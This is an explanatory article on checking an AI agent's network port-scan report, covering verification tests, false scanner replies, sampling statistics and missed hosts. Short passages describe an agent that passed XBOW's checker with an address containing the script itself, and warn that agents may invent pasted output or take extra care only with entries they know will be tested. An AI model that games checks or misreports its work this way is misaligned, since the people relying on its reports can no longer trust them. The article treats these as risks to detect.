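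Vulnerabilities are rare, which is part of the difficulty. Dolan-Gavitt compares the problem to a medical test that is 99 percent accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people also test positive, so only about 1 percent of those who test positive are ill.

Open ports are also rare. If the company's network has 1,200 of them among 4,096,000 address-port pairs, a method that wrongly called 0.1 percent of the other pairs open would add about 4,095 false findings, more than three for every real one. Open ports make up a much larger share of the finished list, so checking it produces fewer false findings. If 1,140 of its 1,200 entries are real, a checker that is right 99 percent of the time would confirm about 1,129 of them and, on average, less than one of the 60 false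 entries. This assumes that the checker doesn't tend to repeat the agent's mistakes.

XBOW has the agent supply evidence, then checks it with ordinary software. For some vulnerabilities, the team hides a random string where an outsider should not be able to read it. If the agent returns the string, it has almost certainly broken in, because it is very unlikely to have guessed the string.

Checking software can also accept false results. One of XBOW's programs opened a web address supplied by an agent to see whether the target website would run an attacker's script. The program did not check what kind of address it was, so one agent passed the test with an address that contained the script itself. A program that checks port findings could have a similar weakness if it accepted a connection log written by the agent. Having the program make the connection itself would be safer.

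Xalgorix, an open-source AI penetration testing tool that can run Nmap, combines a second agent with this kind of software. Help Net Security's *Xalgorix* describes how it works, based on statements by the project's founder, Krishna Kumar:

1. The first agent finds a possible vulnerability and passes it on with its proof.
2. A second agent, the verifier, starts with a fresh context, so it does not inherit the first agent's conversation. Its instructions are to treat the proof as untrusted.
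3. The verifier tests the vulnerability itself, with read-only tools and a limit of eight turns and three minutes.
4. If the verifier answers "confirmed" without a successful retest of its own, the software changes the verdict to "inconclusive".
5. Xalgorix drops a finding only if the verifier disproves it. Findings that the verifier can neither confirm nor disprove go to a person for review.

The fourth step addresses a weakness of ARTEMIS, the system from the university trial, whose own verification module let six false findings through. The criteria for a successful retest depend on the vulnerability. If a flaw lets an attacker run a script on a web page, for example, the script must run during the retest, not just appear as text on the page.

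The same design would work for a port list. The verifier would receive an address and a port number, and the software would accept "confirmed" only after a new connection succeeded. The "inconclusive" category would be useful for ports that do not answer. Like any retest of the list, this would not reveal open ports that the scan missed.

It is also unclear how well Xalgorix's verifier works. Kumar described two internal tests. One pairs small vulnerable applications with secure versions of the same feature, and any vulnerability reported in a secure version counts as a false positive. The other uses real software with a known vulnerability, along with the corrected release. To pass, the tool must find the vulnerability in every run and report nothing in the corrected release. These tests can reveal both missed and false findings, but Help Net Security reports that the project has not published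 any scores and has no plans yet to publish them.

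## How can one reported open port be shown to be real or false?

Suppose the company's report lists port 443 at 10.0.3.17 as open. A checker runs a test, called the reference check, to find out whether it is. Any of five tests can be the reference check, and they catch different errors.

| Reference check | What a pass makes unlikely | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the entry in the raw scan file | The agent invented or miscopied the entry | The scanner received a misleading reply |
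| Repeat the probe | The first reply was a one-time error | A device on the path sends the same misleading reply every time |
| Complete an exchange in the service's own protocol | A device that only completes connections sent the reply | A device imitates the service |
| Probe from another location | A device on the first path alone sent the reply | Both paths cross the same device |
| Ask the host which programs are listening | No program is behind the port | A firewall keeps others from reaching the program |

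### Finding the entry in the raw scan file

The checker looks up 10.0.3.17 in the raw scan file, which is the scanner's original output, and sees whether it lists port 443 as open. This catches entries that the AI invented, misread or filed under the wrong host, without sending anything over the network. A short script can compare all 1,200 entries with the file.

The file has to come straight from the machine that ran the scanner, because the agent could have made up any output it pasted into its report.

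Sometimes a port the agent reported is missing from the file but turns out to be open. An agent that guesses port 443 on a web server will often be right. The finding is then real, but the agent had no evidence for it, which is a reason to doubt its other entries.

### Repeating the probe

The command `nmap -Pn -p 443 10.0.3.17` retests only that port, and `-Pn` makes Nmap do so even if the host ignores pings. A second SYN/ACK makes a one-time error unlikely. An RST is evidence that the port is closed now, but getting no reply is harder to interpret.

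A host may not reply because it has blocked the scanner. In *LZR*, Izhikevich, Teixeira and Durumeric (2021) studied hosts across the public internet that had just answered a SYN. When a second program tried to connect, about 1.6 percent of the apparent services on popular ports and 5 percent on unpopular ports no longer replied. To find out why, the researchers repeated the test on one random port from two addresses, the one that had already scanned the hosts and a new one. Of the hosts that ignored the old address, 70 percent answered the new one.

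A checker who gets no reply should therefore try again from an address that took no part in the scan. A reply to that address doesn't prove that the port runs a legitimate service, because Izhikevich and colleagues found no evidence that hosts that block scanners in this way run any.

The checker's own tool can also give a wrong result. Pittman (2023) reports in *A Comparative Analysis of Port Scanning Tool Efficacy* that ZMap and Masscan did not work properly on a closed virtual network, although their packets reached the targets, while Nmap worked on the same network. Before trusting a failed retest, the checker should run the same command against a port known to be open.

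### Why a SYN/ACK does not prove a service

Some firewalls reply to a SYN on behalf of the computers behind them, to protect them from floods of fake connection attempts. The firewall sends the SYN/ACK itself and contacts the real computer only after the sender completes the handshake. If the computer refuses the connection, the firewall resets the sender's connection. Nmap's default scan stops after the SYN/ACK, so it records the port as open even if the computer would have refused the connection.

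To measure how common such replies are, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned random 1 percent samples of public IPv4 addresses, on 37 ports with well-known uses and 2,000 random ports. Their scanner completed the handshake, sent two newline characters and waited up to 100 seconds for an acknowledgment. A working TCP connection should acknowledge the newlines whatever program is listening, even though they mean little to most services.

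On average, 16 percent of the apparent services on popular ports (six ports, including 80, 443 and 22) and 40 percent of those on unpopular ports never acknowledged the data. On the popular ports, the other side reset the connection right after the handshake in 73 percent of these failures. In another 13 percent, the other side announced that it could accept zero bytes of data, and such hosts almost never raised that limit. On unpopular ports, resets made up 34 percent of the failures and zero-byte limits 26 percent.

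A counter in each packet suggested that separate devices were replying. Every router on the way lowers this counter by one. In the largest network that announced a limit of zero bytes, the counter indicated that the sender of the SYN/ACK was one step closer to the scanner than the sender of the later reset.

These scans date from 2019 and 2020 and cover the public internet, so their percentages do not apply to a company's internal network. Pittman tested Nmap, ZMap and Masscan on a simple local network of 20 virtual machines with known services, and each tool found every service and reported no false ones. No firewall was answering for the hosts, so a SYN/ACK was a reliable sign of an open port. How far the checker can trust a SYN/ACK depends on what lies between the scanner and the target.

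### Using the service's own protocol

A stronger test is to use the service as an ordinary client would. For port 443, the checker completes a TLS handshake to set up an encrypted connection, then requests a web page. For port 22, the checker connects and waits, because an SSH remote-login server sends an identification message first.

An acknowledgment of data is not enough to show that a reported open port is real. Izhikevich and colleagues found that about 2 percent of addresses acknowledged data on more than 60,000 ports without using any protocol that the researchers could identify. They traced this behavior to a firewall product, F5's BIG-IP.

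If the exchange fails, the port may still be open, because the program behind it may use a different protocol. Among services that acknowledged data, 27 percent on popular ports and 63 percent on unpopular ones did not complete an exchange in the protocol assigned to the port. Izhikevich and colleagues worked out an efficient order for trying other protocols. The scanner first waits for the server to send something, and if nothing comes, it tries TLS. On ports with an assigned use, these two steps found 80.3 percent of the unexpected services that the researchers could identify. Adding web, domain-name and PPTP (a private network protocol) requests raised the share above 99 percent.

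Sending a server the wrong first message can make the next one fail. After the researchers sent an ordinary web request to TLS servers, 29 percent of the TLS handshakes that followed failed, but 99 percent of hosts accepted the correct exchange again in under two minutes. A checker who has tried the wrong protocol should therefore wait two minutes and try again before giving up.

The reply must also be one that only the reported service would give. ARTEMIS mistook a "200 OK" response for a successful login when the site had only returned its login page. A checker can misread a generic reply from a port in the same way.

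### The hosts that appeared after Iran's internet shutdowns

In 2026, one of the best-known internet scans reported millions of false findings that looked real. Iran cut itself off from the global internet from January 8 to 25 and again from March 1 to May 26. In *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026) tracked both shutdowns using data from Censys, a company that scans the internet every day. Censys listed about 935,000 hosts in Iran before the first shutdown and more than three million after each shutdown ended, about 3.6 times as many.

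Iran had not gained that many computers. The hosts came from about 20,000 blocks of 256 addresses, only 16 percent more than before, but the average block now had 164 hosts instead of 53. About 89 percent of all the listed hosts showed an open UDP port 5353 and sent no identifying information. Devices such as printers use this port to announce their services on a local network through multicast DNS. In Turkey, the comparison country, the count stayed in its normal range.

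To find out what was replying, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka sent a standard multicast DNS query to all 5,120 addresses in 20 of the affected blocks from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York. About 93 percent of the addresses answered the queries sent from each of the first four cities. Only 67 percent answered those sent from New York, because more queries got lost.

Someone who retested a few of these entries would have confirmed nearly all of them. But several details show that the replies did not come from thousands of separate devices:

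- Every reply consisted of the same 46 bytes, which repeated the question and contained no answer.
- At each location, 31 to 37 of 39 network and broadcast addresses replied. These are the first and last addresses of a block, which normally stand for the network itself and for all its devices at once, so no single device can have them.
- A query for a random name that does not exist got no such reply. It often produced an ICMP "port unreachable" error instead, which is the sign of a closed UDP port.
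- Only about 2 percent of the addresses ran a web server, and at most 0.5 percent accepted SSH connections.

The second point has a small weakness, because an address ending in 0 or 255 can belong to a device if the network is larger than 256 addresses. But it is very unlikely that nearly all such addresses would belong to devices and that every device would send the same 46 bytes. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka conclude that a device at Iran's international gateway recognized the standard query and injected the replies. Their study is a preprint, and they could not examine the device, so its exact position is an inference with much weaker support than the finding that the hosts were not real.

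These false findings would have passed most of the tests in the table. The raw data listed them, a repeated probe got the same reply, and so did probes from several countries. The reply also had the correct format for the protocol. Repeating a probe doesn't expose a device that injects replies automatically, because such a device is very consistent. The retest in New York would have been misleading in a different way, since about a third of the entries would have failed only because of lost packets.

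China's internet filter caused a similar error on a larger scale. Zirngibl, Steger and colleagues (2022), in *Rusty Clusters?*, examined the IPv6 Hitlist, a public list of responsive addresses in IPv6, the newer and much larger address format. Since 2018, the list had wrongly listed 134 million addresses as answering domain-name queries on UDP port 53. The scan queried every address for www.google.com, a name that the filter blocks by injecting false answers. When the researchers queried the same addresses for a domain of their own, they got no reply.

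Zirngibl and colleagues then devised a test that is very hard to pass by accident. For each of the remaining 140,000 or so addresses, they made up a unique name within their own domain and sent the address a request to look it up. A working lookup service has to forward the request to the researchers' server, where they could see it arrive. About 4.6 percent of the addresses returned the right answer, with a matching request arriving from the same address. Another 93.8 percent returned a proper error message, which a real server also does when it rejects a lookup from a client it doesn't serve.

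### Choosing another location

A second location helps only if its path to the target avoids the device that may be sending false replies. All five locations in the Iran study were outside the country, so their queries crossed the same gateway. For the company, the best second location is usually a machine in the same block as the target, with no firewall between them.

If port 443 looks open from outside the block but closed from inside, a device along the path probably answered the outside scan. If a port is open from inside but filtered from outside, like port 135 in Nmap's example, that suggests the service is real and a firewall protects it.

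Probing from another location also helps when packets get lost. Durumeric and colleagues pass on the advice to scan from two or three places with different routes instead of sending several probes from one place, because probes from the same scanner often get lost together.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that should find nothing. If it finds something, the method is producing false results. In a port check, the simplest control is to probe an address that has no device. Suppose company records show that 10.0.3.200 is unused. The checker probes port 443 at both that address and 10.0.3.17. If both reply with a SYN/ACK, then a SYN/ACK from this address block is not evidence of a service.

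The IPv6 Hitlist routinely runs this kind of control, as *IPv6 Hitlist Service* (Gasser, Sattler and colleagues, 2026) describes. The service picks 16 random addresses in each block it checks and sends each one a ping and a probe to TCP port 80. IPv6 blocks are so large that a random address almost never belongs to a device, so if all 16 reply, the service leaves the whole block out of its main scan. In May 2026 this step removed 678 million of the 5.24 billion addresses on the input list.

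A threshold of 16 out of 16 is strict. Gasser and colleagues note that blocks belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites for others, often return fewer than 16 replies, possibly because of limits on ping replies. The researchers cite a suggestion to lower the threshold to as few as 10.

Another control is to test other ports on the same host. Izhikevich and colleagues tested five random high-numbered ports on each host, which filtered out 99.9 percent of the hosts that respond on nearly every port. If a host has four open ports among the 65,535 that a full scan covers, the chance that any of five random ports is open is about 0.03 percent. A host that answers on all five is therefore almost certainly behind a device that answers on every port.

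A third control is to query a different name, as with the random name in Iran. The IPv6 Hitlist at first kept sending queries for www.google.com and filtered out the false answers afterwards, to keep its results comparable over time. The filter missed some, and in 2023 the service switched to a domain that China does not block.

A checker can look for uniform replies without sending more probes by comparing the replies already collected. Warning signs include the same bytes from every address, or a block in which nearly every address has the same port open. In *Packed to the Brim*, Sattler, Zirngibl and colleagues (2023) looked for such blocks in IPv4 on 161 ports. On some ports, the blocks contained up to 70 percent of all addresses that replied. Depending on the service, addresses outside the blocks were up to three times as likely to complete an exchange in the service's own protocol.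 Sattler and colleagues also offer a free tool that lists these blocks from ZMap's output.

However, the open ports in a uniform block can be real. Companies that deliver websites for others often let a whole block of addresses reach the same group of servers, so every address leads to a real service. Zirngibl and colleagues found at least 15 million domains in IPv6 blocks of this kind. If a control fails or the replies look uniform, the checker should stop relying on SYN/ACKs for that block and use the service's protocol or query the host.

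### Asking the host itself

An administrator who can log in to 10.0.3.17 can list the programs waiting for connections. On Linux, `ss -tulpn` shows the listening TCP and UDP ports with the program behind each one, and on Windows, `netstat -ano` shows the ports with process IDs. If a web server is listening on port 443, the reply very probably came from it. If nothing is listening there, something else sent the reply. This test doesn't depend on network replies, so no device on the network path can change the result.

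The host's list of listening ports can disagree with the scan even when both are accurate. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine, so a scanner elsewhere should not find it. A firewall can also block a port on which a program is listening.

The address 10.0.3.17 may belong to a load balancer, a device that distributes connections among several servers. Those servers may use another port number, such as 8443. To check them, the administrator has to look them up in the load balancer's settings.

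Running a command on the host itself requires more access than the other tests, and a company may not be able to log in to every printer or camera. This test is most useful for entries where the other tests disagree, and for blocks that fail a negative control. The checker or the administrator should run the command, not the agent.

### Ports that changed after the scan

A retest shows the state of the port now, while the report describes its state during the scan. In between, an administrator may have stopped the web server, or a laptop may have left the network and its address gone to another device. A finding is false, and counts against the report's precision, only if the port was not open during the scan. If the port closed later, the finding was correct but is now out of date.

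Such changes can be frequent. Zirngibl and colleagues compared consecutive scans for the IPv6 Hitlist, taken one to five days apart. Between one scan and the next, 200,000 to 500,000 addresses started or stopped responding, on a list of about three million. Many of those that stopped came back later. A company's servers probably change much less often, but its laptops and phones may change as often as the addresses on the list.

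Scan databases add their own delay. Censys keeps listing hosts for up to 72 hours after they stop responding. When Iran's second shutdown began on March 1, Censys still listed 3.4 million hosts there, but 99.1 percent of them had stopped responding and were waiting for removal. Someone who retested entries from that day's list would have rejected almost all of them, and the retest alone could not have shown which were real the day before.

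The raw scan file helps to separate the cases, because it records what the scanner found and when.

| Raw scan file | Retest | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open | SYN/ACK | Something still answers; the service's protocol can show whether it is a service |
| Open | RST | The port closed after the scan, or another device sent the first reply |
| Open | No reply | The host left, a firewall blocks the checker, or packets got lost |
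| Not open | SYN/ACK | The port opened after the scan, the scanner missed it, or the agent guessed correctly |
| Not open | RST | The agent invented, misread or misplaced the entry |

For the second row, the checker needs evidence from the host. If the web server's log shows that it was running during the scan and stopped an hour later, the finding was correct. If no program has ever used port 443 on that machine, the finding was false, even though the agent copied the scanner's output accurately. For laptops and phones, the network's record of which device had which address can show whether the checker is testing the same machine.

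If no log exists, the checker should record the entry as unresolved, because counting it as false could blame the agent for an ordinary change, and counting it as real could hide an error. Retesting within a few hours of the scan keeps such entries few.

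## What does a sample of confirmed findings prove about the rest?

The company's checker retested 30 of the 1,200 findings and confirmed all 30. If the checker picked them at random, we can calculate how many of the 1,200 could still be false. This result applies only to findings in the report. To estimate how many open ports the report left out, the checker would need a separate sample of ports not reported as open.

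### From 30 confirmed findings to an upper bound

Suppose 20 percent of the findings were false. One finding picked at random would have an 80 percent chance of being real, and two would both be real about 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). All 30 findings in the sample would be real only about 0.1 percent of the time (0.8^30), so a report with that many errors would almost certainly fail the check. But if 5 percent were false, all 30 would be real about 21 percent of the time (0.95^30), so a clean sample would not be very surprising.

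In general, if a share *p* of the findings is false, *n* random checks all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the share at which this probability is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 checks, the bound is 9.5 percent, or about 114 of the 1,200 findings, so a checker who confirmed all 30 can't rule out that more than 100 findings are false.

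A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same bound, about 3/*n* after *n* checks without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 checks, the rule gives 10 percent instead of 9.5.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who often took a record without complications as proof of safety. It applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

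### How many checks a lower bound takes

The same formula gives the number of checks a person needs to reach a chosen bound, provided that none of them fails.

| False share to rule out | Checks needed, very long list | Checks needed, list of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 57 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 264 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 932 |

Lowering the bound from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about ten times as many checks on a very long list. The exact length of a long list hardly matters, so 59 clean checks rule out a 5 percent share of false findings whether the list has 10,000 entries or ten million.

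On a shorter list, fewer checks are enough because the checker never tests the same entry twice. Each real finding drawn leaves one fewer among the unchecked entries, so the next draw is slightly more likely to hit a false one. If *D* of *N* findings are false, the chance that the first check passes is (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it does, the chance that the second passes is (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the exact chance that every check in the sample passes.

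For the company, this correction lowers the limit only from 114 false findings to 112. It matters more when the sample is a large part of the list. Suppose the checker retests 30 of the 40 most severe entries and all 30 pass. The simple formula would put the limit at 9.5 percent, or nearly four false entries, but the exact calculation shows that probably no more than two are false.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that the simple formula is suitable when the sample is less than a tenth of the list. Ignoring the correction is safe for a clean sample, because the simple formula then gives a bound that is slightly too high.

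The correction also shows how hard it is to prove that a list contains no errors. If exactly one of the 1,200 findings is false, a sample catches it only by including that entry. To rule out a single false finding with 95 percent confidence, the checker would have to retest 1,140 entries, and retesting all 1,200 would take little more work.

### When a check fails

Suppose one of the 30 findings turns out to be false. The false share in the sample is 3.3 percent, but the share in the whole list could be much higher. To calculate the upper bound, the checker looks for the false share at which a sample of 30 would contain one false finding or none only 5 percent of the time:

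(1 − *p*)^30 + 30*p*(1 − *p*)^29 = 0.05

The solution is 14.9 percent, or nearly 180 of the 1,200 findings. This calculation works for any number of failures. It is called the exact method, or the Clopper-Pearson method after the statisticians who published it in 1934.

| False findings in 30 checks | False share in the sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 14.9% |
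| 2 | 6.7% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 23.9% |

These are one-sided bounds, which limit only how high the false share could be. A two-sided 95 percent interval, like those given earlier for ARTEMIS, also has a lower end and splits the 5 percent chance of error between the two ends, so its upper end is higher. With no failures in 30 checks, the two-sided interval reaches 11.6 percent instead of 9.5. Software often calculates the two-sided interval by default. In SciPy, a free Python library, `binomtest(1, 30, alternative="less").proportion_ci(0.95)` gives the one-sided bound for one failure in 30.

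The "plus or minus" formula in many textbooks is not suitable here. It estimates uncertainty from the variation within the sample, so a sample with no failures gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this happens in small tests of language models. It recommends the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower than the exact interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on sets of 30 pass-or-fail results. The t interval, a common textbook method, was supposed to contain the true value 95 percent of the time but did so only about 84 percent of the time. The Wilson interval contained it about 96 percent of the time.

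Klie and colleagues prefer the exact method because it doesn't understate the uncertainty, even though it can require more checks than necessary. That reason is stronger when checking a port list than when comparing two models, because the checker mainly wants to avoid trusting a bad report.

Unresolved entries need a decision too. Auditors in the UK face a similar problem when they can't test a selected item by any suitable method. *ISA (UK) 530* (2022), the sampling standard from their regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), requires them to treat that item as an error.

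A port checker could use this rule to calculate the upper bound without concluding that the agent made a mistake. If 29 findings are real and one is unresolved, counting the unresolved one as false gives a bound of 14.9 percent. Leaving it out gives 9.8 percent, which is too low if unresolved entries are more likely than others to be false, as they may well be.

### What "95 percent confidence" means

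The number of false findings in a finished report is fixed, and chance affects only which entries the checker draws. The bound of 9.5 percent therefore does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that fewer than 9.5 percent of the findings are false.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is. If many checkers each drew a random sample and calculated a bound this way, at least 95 percent of their bounds would be at or above the actual share of false findings in the list they sampled, though any single bound could still be too low.

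To say how probable it is that the false share is below some value, the checker also needs an estimate of what was probable before the check, known in Bayesian statistics as a prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a convenient family of priors called beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior carries about as much information as having seen *a* false findings in *a* + *b* checks. If *n* more checks turn up *r* false findings, the updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

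Suppose the same agent produced earlier reports on similar networks, and about 2 percent of their findings were false. The checker might choose a Beta(1, 49) prior, which gives the earlier reports the weight of 50 checks. After 30 new checks without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 79). The false share then has a 95 percent probability of being below 3.7 percent, and its expected value is about 1.3 percent.

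The earlier reports account for the entire difference between 3.7 and 9.5 percent. If the company has since changed the model, the prompt or the network, those reports may be weak evidence about the new report. A prior that treats every false share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives a bound of 9.2 percent, almost the same as the ordinary bound of 9.5 percent.

Winkler and colleagues warn that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to very different results when a sample has no failures. After ten checks with no failures, the 95 percent Bayesian upper bound on the false share could be anywhere from nearly zero to 23.8 percent, depending on the prior. They argue that people should use what they know and state it openly. For a port list, the checker can report the ordinary bound next to the Bayesian one, so that a reader who doubts the prior still has a figure to use.

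In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) use Bayesian reasoning to estimate how likely it is that AI output contains no false claims, given that a partial check found none. Their model starts with even odds that the output is entirely correct or contains a fixed number of false claims. They tested its predictions on sets of claims assembled from two fact-checking datasets, whose labels already showed which claims were supported.

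When a set was equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain two false claims, passing five checks raised the probability that it was entirely correct from 50 percent to 82 percent for sets of 10 claims, but only to 53 percent for sets of 80, although the larger sets passed more often. To reach 80 percent, a checker would need to verify 5 of 10 claims or 40 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak assume that every check is correct, and they did not test reports written by a language model. But the same arithmetic applies to a port list, and the company's list is 15 times as long as their largest sets.

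### Drawing the sample

All these calculations depend on random selection. Under the FRC's standard, haphazard selection, in which a person picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias, is unsuitable for statistical sampling. Someone who scrolls through a port list and picks 30 "random" entries may favor familiar services or avoid hosts that are hard to reach, and nobody can calculate how much this affects the result.

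A better procedure takes only a few minutes:

1. Wait until the agent has finished the report, and save a copy that it cannot change.
2. Put each address-port pair on its own line, remove duplicates, and number the lines from 1 to 1,200.
3. Have a program pick the numbers. On Linux, `shuf -i 1-1200 -n 30` prints 30 different ones.
4. Retest exactly those entries and record every result, including failures and unresolved entries.

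The checker should draw the sample after the agent has reported its results, because an agent that knows which entries will be tested could verify those more carefully than the rest. For the same reason, the checker should be the one to run the selection command. Replacing an entry that is inconvenient to test with an easier one would make the sample no longer random.

Taking every 40th entry can produce a misleading sample if the list has a regular pattern. Suppose every host has the same four open ports, listed in the same order. Every 40th entry would then be the same port on a different host, and the sample would include no findings for the other three ports. Picking random hosts and retesting all their ports, instead of picking random entries, can also make the calculated bound too low, because false findings may cluster on a few hosts.

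A random sample can miss parts of the network. If each of the company's 16 blocks has 75 findings, 30 random entries will on average miss about two blocks. The checker can avoid this by stratifying, which means dividing the list into groups and drawing a random sample from each. Two entries from each block make 32 checks. If all pass, the bound for the whole list is 8.9 percent, and the checker has tested something in every block. The ordinary formula is safe here because each block contributes the same share of its findings.

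The bound for a single block is still very weak. Two clean checks can't rule out that three quarters of that block's findings are false. The FRC makes the general point that a sample from one group supports conclusions only about that group. The checker can therefore divide the list in whatever way fits the likely errors and give each important group enough checks of its own:

- **By service:** Suppose 60 of the 1,200 findings are UDP ports, which an agent may misread more often than TCP ports. A random sample of 30 would contain no UDP ports about 21 percent of the time. The checker could retest all 60 or draw a separate sample from them.
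- **By severity:** Suppose the checker retests all 40 severe findings and a random 59 of the other 1,160, and every check passes. The severe findings are then all confirmed, and about 57 of the others could still be false. That is just under 5 percent of the whole list.

Adding up separate bounds can be misleading. Suppose the checker retests 30 findings in each of the 16 blocks and all 480 pass. Treating the 480 checks as one sample gives a bound of about 0.6 percent on the share of the whole list that could be false. The simple formula gives each block a bound of 9.5 percent, and combining those bounds gives 9.5 percent for the whole list. That figure is too pessimistic because it is very unlikely that every block would be that bad and still pass. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem in comparisons of medical risks, where combining several rule-of-three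 bounds makes the result more pessimistic than intended.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as a pass

A company that only has to decide whether to use the report may not need to know precisely what share of its findings are false. Acceptance sampling is a method for such decisions. The US military first applied it to bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to use. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the method's main purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

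In the simplest plan, the checker decides how many items to test and how many failures to allow before looking at any results. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* explains that every plan can lead to two kinds of error. The risk of rejecting a good batch is called the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one is the consumer's risk.

Suppose the company considers a list good if 1 percent of its findings are false and bad if 5 percent are. The table compares three plans using the formula for long lists.

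| Plan | Chance of accepting the bad list | Chance of rejecting the good list |
|---|---|---|
| 30 checks, no failures allowed | 21% | 26% |
| 59 checks, no failures allowed | 5% | 45% |
| 181 checks, up to 4 failures allowed | 5% | 4% |

The usual spot check of 30 findings does poorly both at rejecting the bad list and at accepting the good one. With 59 checks, the company rarely accepts the bad list, but it rejects the good one almost half the time. To keep both risks at 5 percent or less, it needs about three times as many checks and must allow a few failures. Whether the extra checks are worthwhile depends on what happens to a rejected list. If the company can retest the whole list with a program, rejecting a good one does little harm, and 59 checks may be enough.

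The checker has to choose the sampling plan before starting, because changing it afterwards raises the risk of accepting a bad report. For example, if 10 percent of the findings in a list are false, a sample of 30 will all pass about 4 percent of the time. If the checker responds to a failed sample by drawing another 30 and accepts the list if those pass, the chance of accepting it rises to about 8 percent. A plan can include a second sample, but it has to state in advance when to draw it and how to combine the two results.

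Some plans test one item at a time and stop once the evidence is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset of 3,380 sentences, 6.4 percent of which had labeling errors. Their stricter plan treated an error rate of 1 percent as acceptable and 3 percent as unacceptable. It required 585 checks with a single sample, but only about 92 on average when sentences were tested one at a time. The reduction was much smaller for a dataset with an error rate of about 2 percent, between the two limits. The single sample required 682 checks for that dataset, and the one-at-a-time plans took between about 460 and 630 on average.

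### Finding the cause of a failure

A false finding in the sample raises the upper bound and can also lead the checker to other false findings. The FRC requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error they find. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, the FRC suggests finding and testing all the items with that feature. The same approach works for a port list.

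| Cause of the false finding | Entries to check next |
|---|---|
| The agent invented or miscopied it | All 1,200, against the raw scan file |
| The agent listed an unanswered UDP port as open | All UDP entries |
| A device on the network path answered for the host | All entries behind that device, using each service's own protocol |
| Splitting the output moved ports to the wrong host | All hosts next to a split |

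The FRC allows auditors to call an error an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra tests show with a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the remaining items. By that standard, a checker could not dismiss a single false finding in a port list as a typing mistake by the agent, since an agent that miscopied one entry may have miscopied others.

After correcting the list, the checker should draw a new random sample from it. Removing the false finding and reporting the other 29 as "29 out of 29 confirmed" would make a failed sample look clean. If the investigation doesn't reveal a cause, the checker can't tell which other entries are affected and should retest the whole list.

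NIST describes a common policy in which inspectors test every item in a rejected batch and replace the defective ones. Suppose the company does this with a report whenever any of 59 sampled findings is false, and the full retest catches every false finding. By NIST's formula, an average of at most about 0.6 percent of findings would still be false over many reports of 1,200 findings. Reports with many false findings usually fail the sample and get a full retest, and those that pass usually have few. This is a long-run average, so a single accepted report could still be much worse.

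## How are missed hosts and ports found?

To find what a scan missed, the checker needs information from outside the report. The checker can probe ports the report leaves out, look for services the company knows it runs, compare the report with other records, or run another scan.

Suppose 1,500 of the company's 4,096,000 address-port pairs are open. The agent's 1,200 findings are all real, but it skipped the last of the 16 blocks, which contains the other 300 open ports. The report's precision is therefore 100 percent and its recall is 80 percent.

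### Why scans miss open ports

Even a scanner that probes every address misses some services. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020) measured how many in *On the Origin of Scanning*. In late 2019 they scanned almost the entire public IPv4 internet three times, each time running scans at once from a Censys server and from universities and research institutes in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States. They looked for ordinary web servers (HTTP), encrypted web servers (HTTPS) and remote-login servers (SSH). They counted a host as real if it completed an exchange in the service's own protocol with at least one of the scanners.

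A single location sending one probe per address missed on average 1.6 to 8.4 percent of HTTP hosts, 1.5 to 4.6 percent of HTTPS hosts and 8.3 to 18.2 percent of SSH hosts, depending on the location. The true shares are probably higher, because the count excludes hosts that no location could reach.

About half of the missing hosts were missing only temporarily, meaning the same location reached them in another of the three scans. Sending a second probe to make up for lost packets helped little, because when a location lost at least one of its two probes to a host, it lost both in more than 93 percent of cases. Adding a location raised the median share of HTTP hosts found much more than adding a probe did.

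| Scanning locations | One probe per address | Two probes per address |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Two | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Three | 99.1% | 99.4% |

A second probe cut the missing share from 4.5 percent to 3.1 percent. If misses were independent, it would have cut the share to about 0.2 percent. One reason for the difference is that connections fail for minutes or hours at a time, so two probes sent back to back are lost in the same outage. Between 14 and 36 percent of the temporary losses coincided with a short outage. In one scan from Brazil, 8 percent of the temporarily missing hosts disappeared within a single hour, across 39 percent of the networks scanned. Wan and colleagues therefore advise researchers who scan from only one location to wait between probes or repeat the whole scan.

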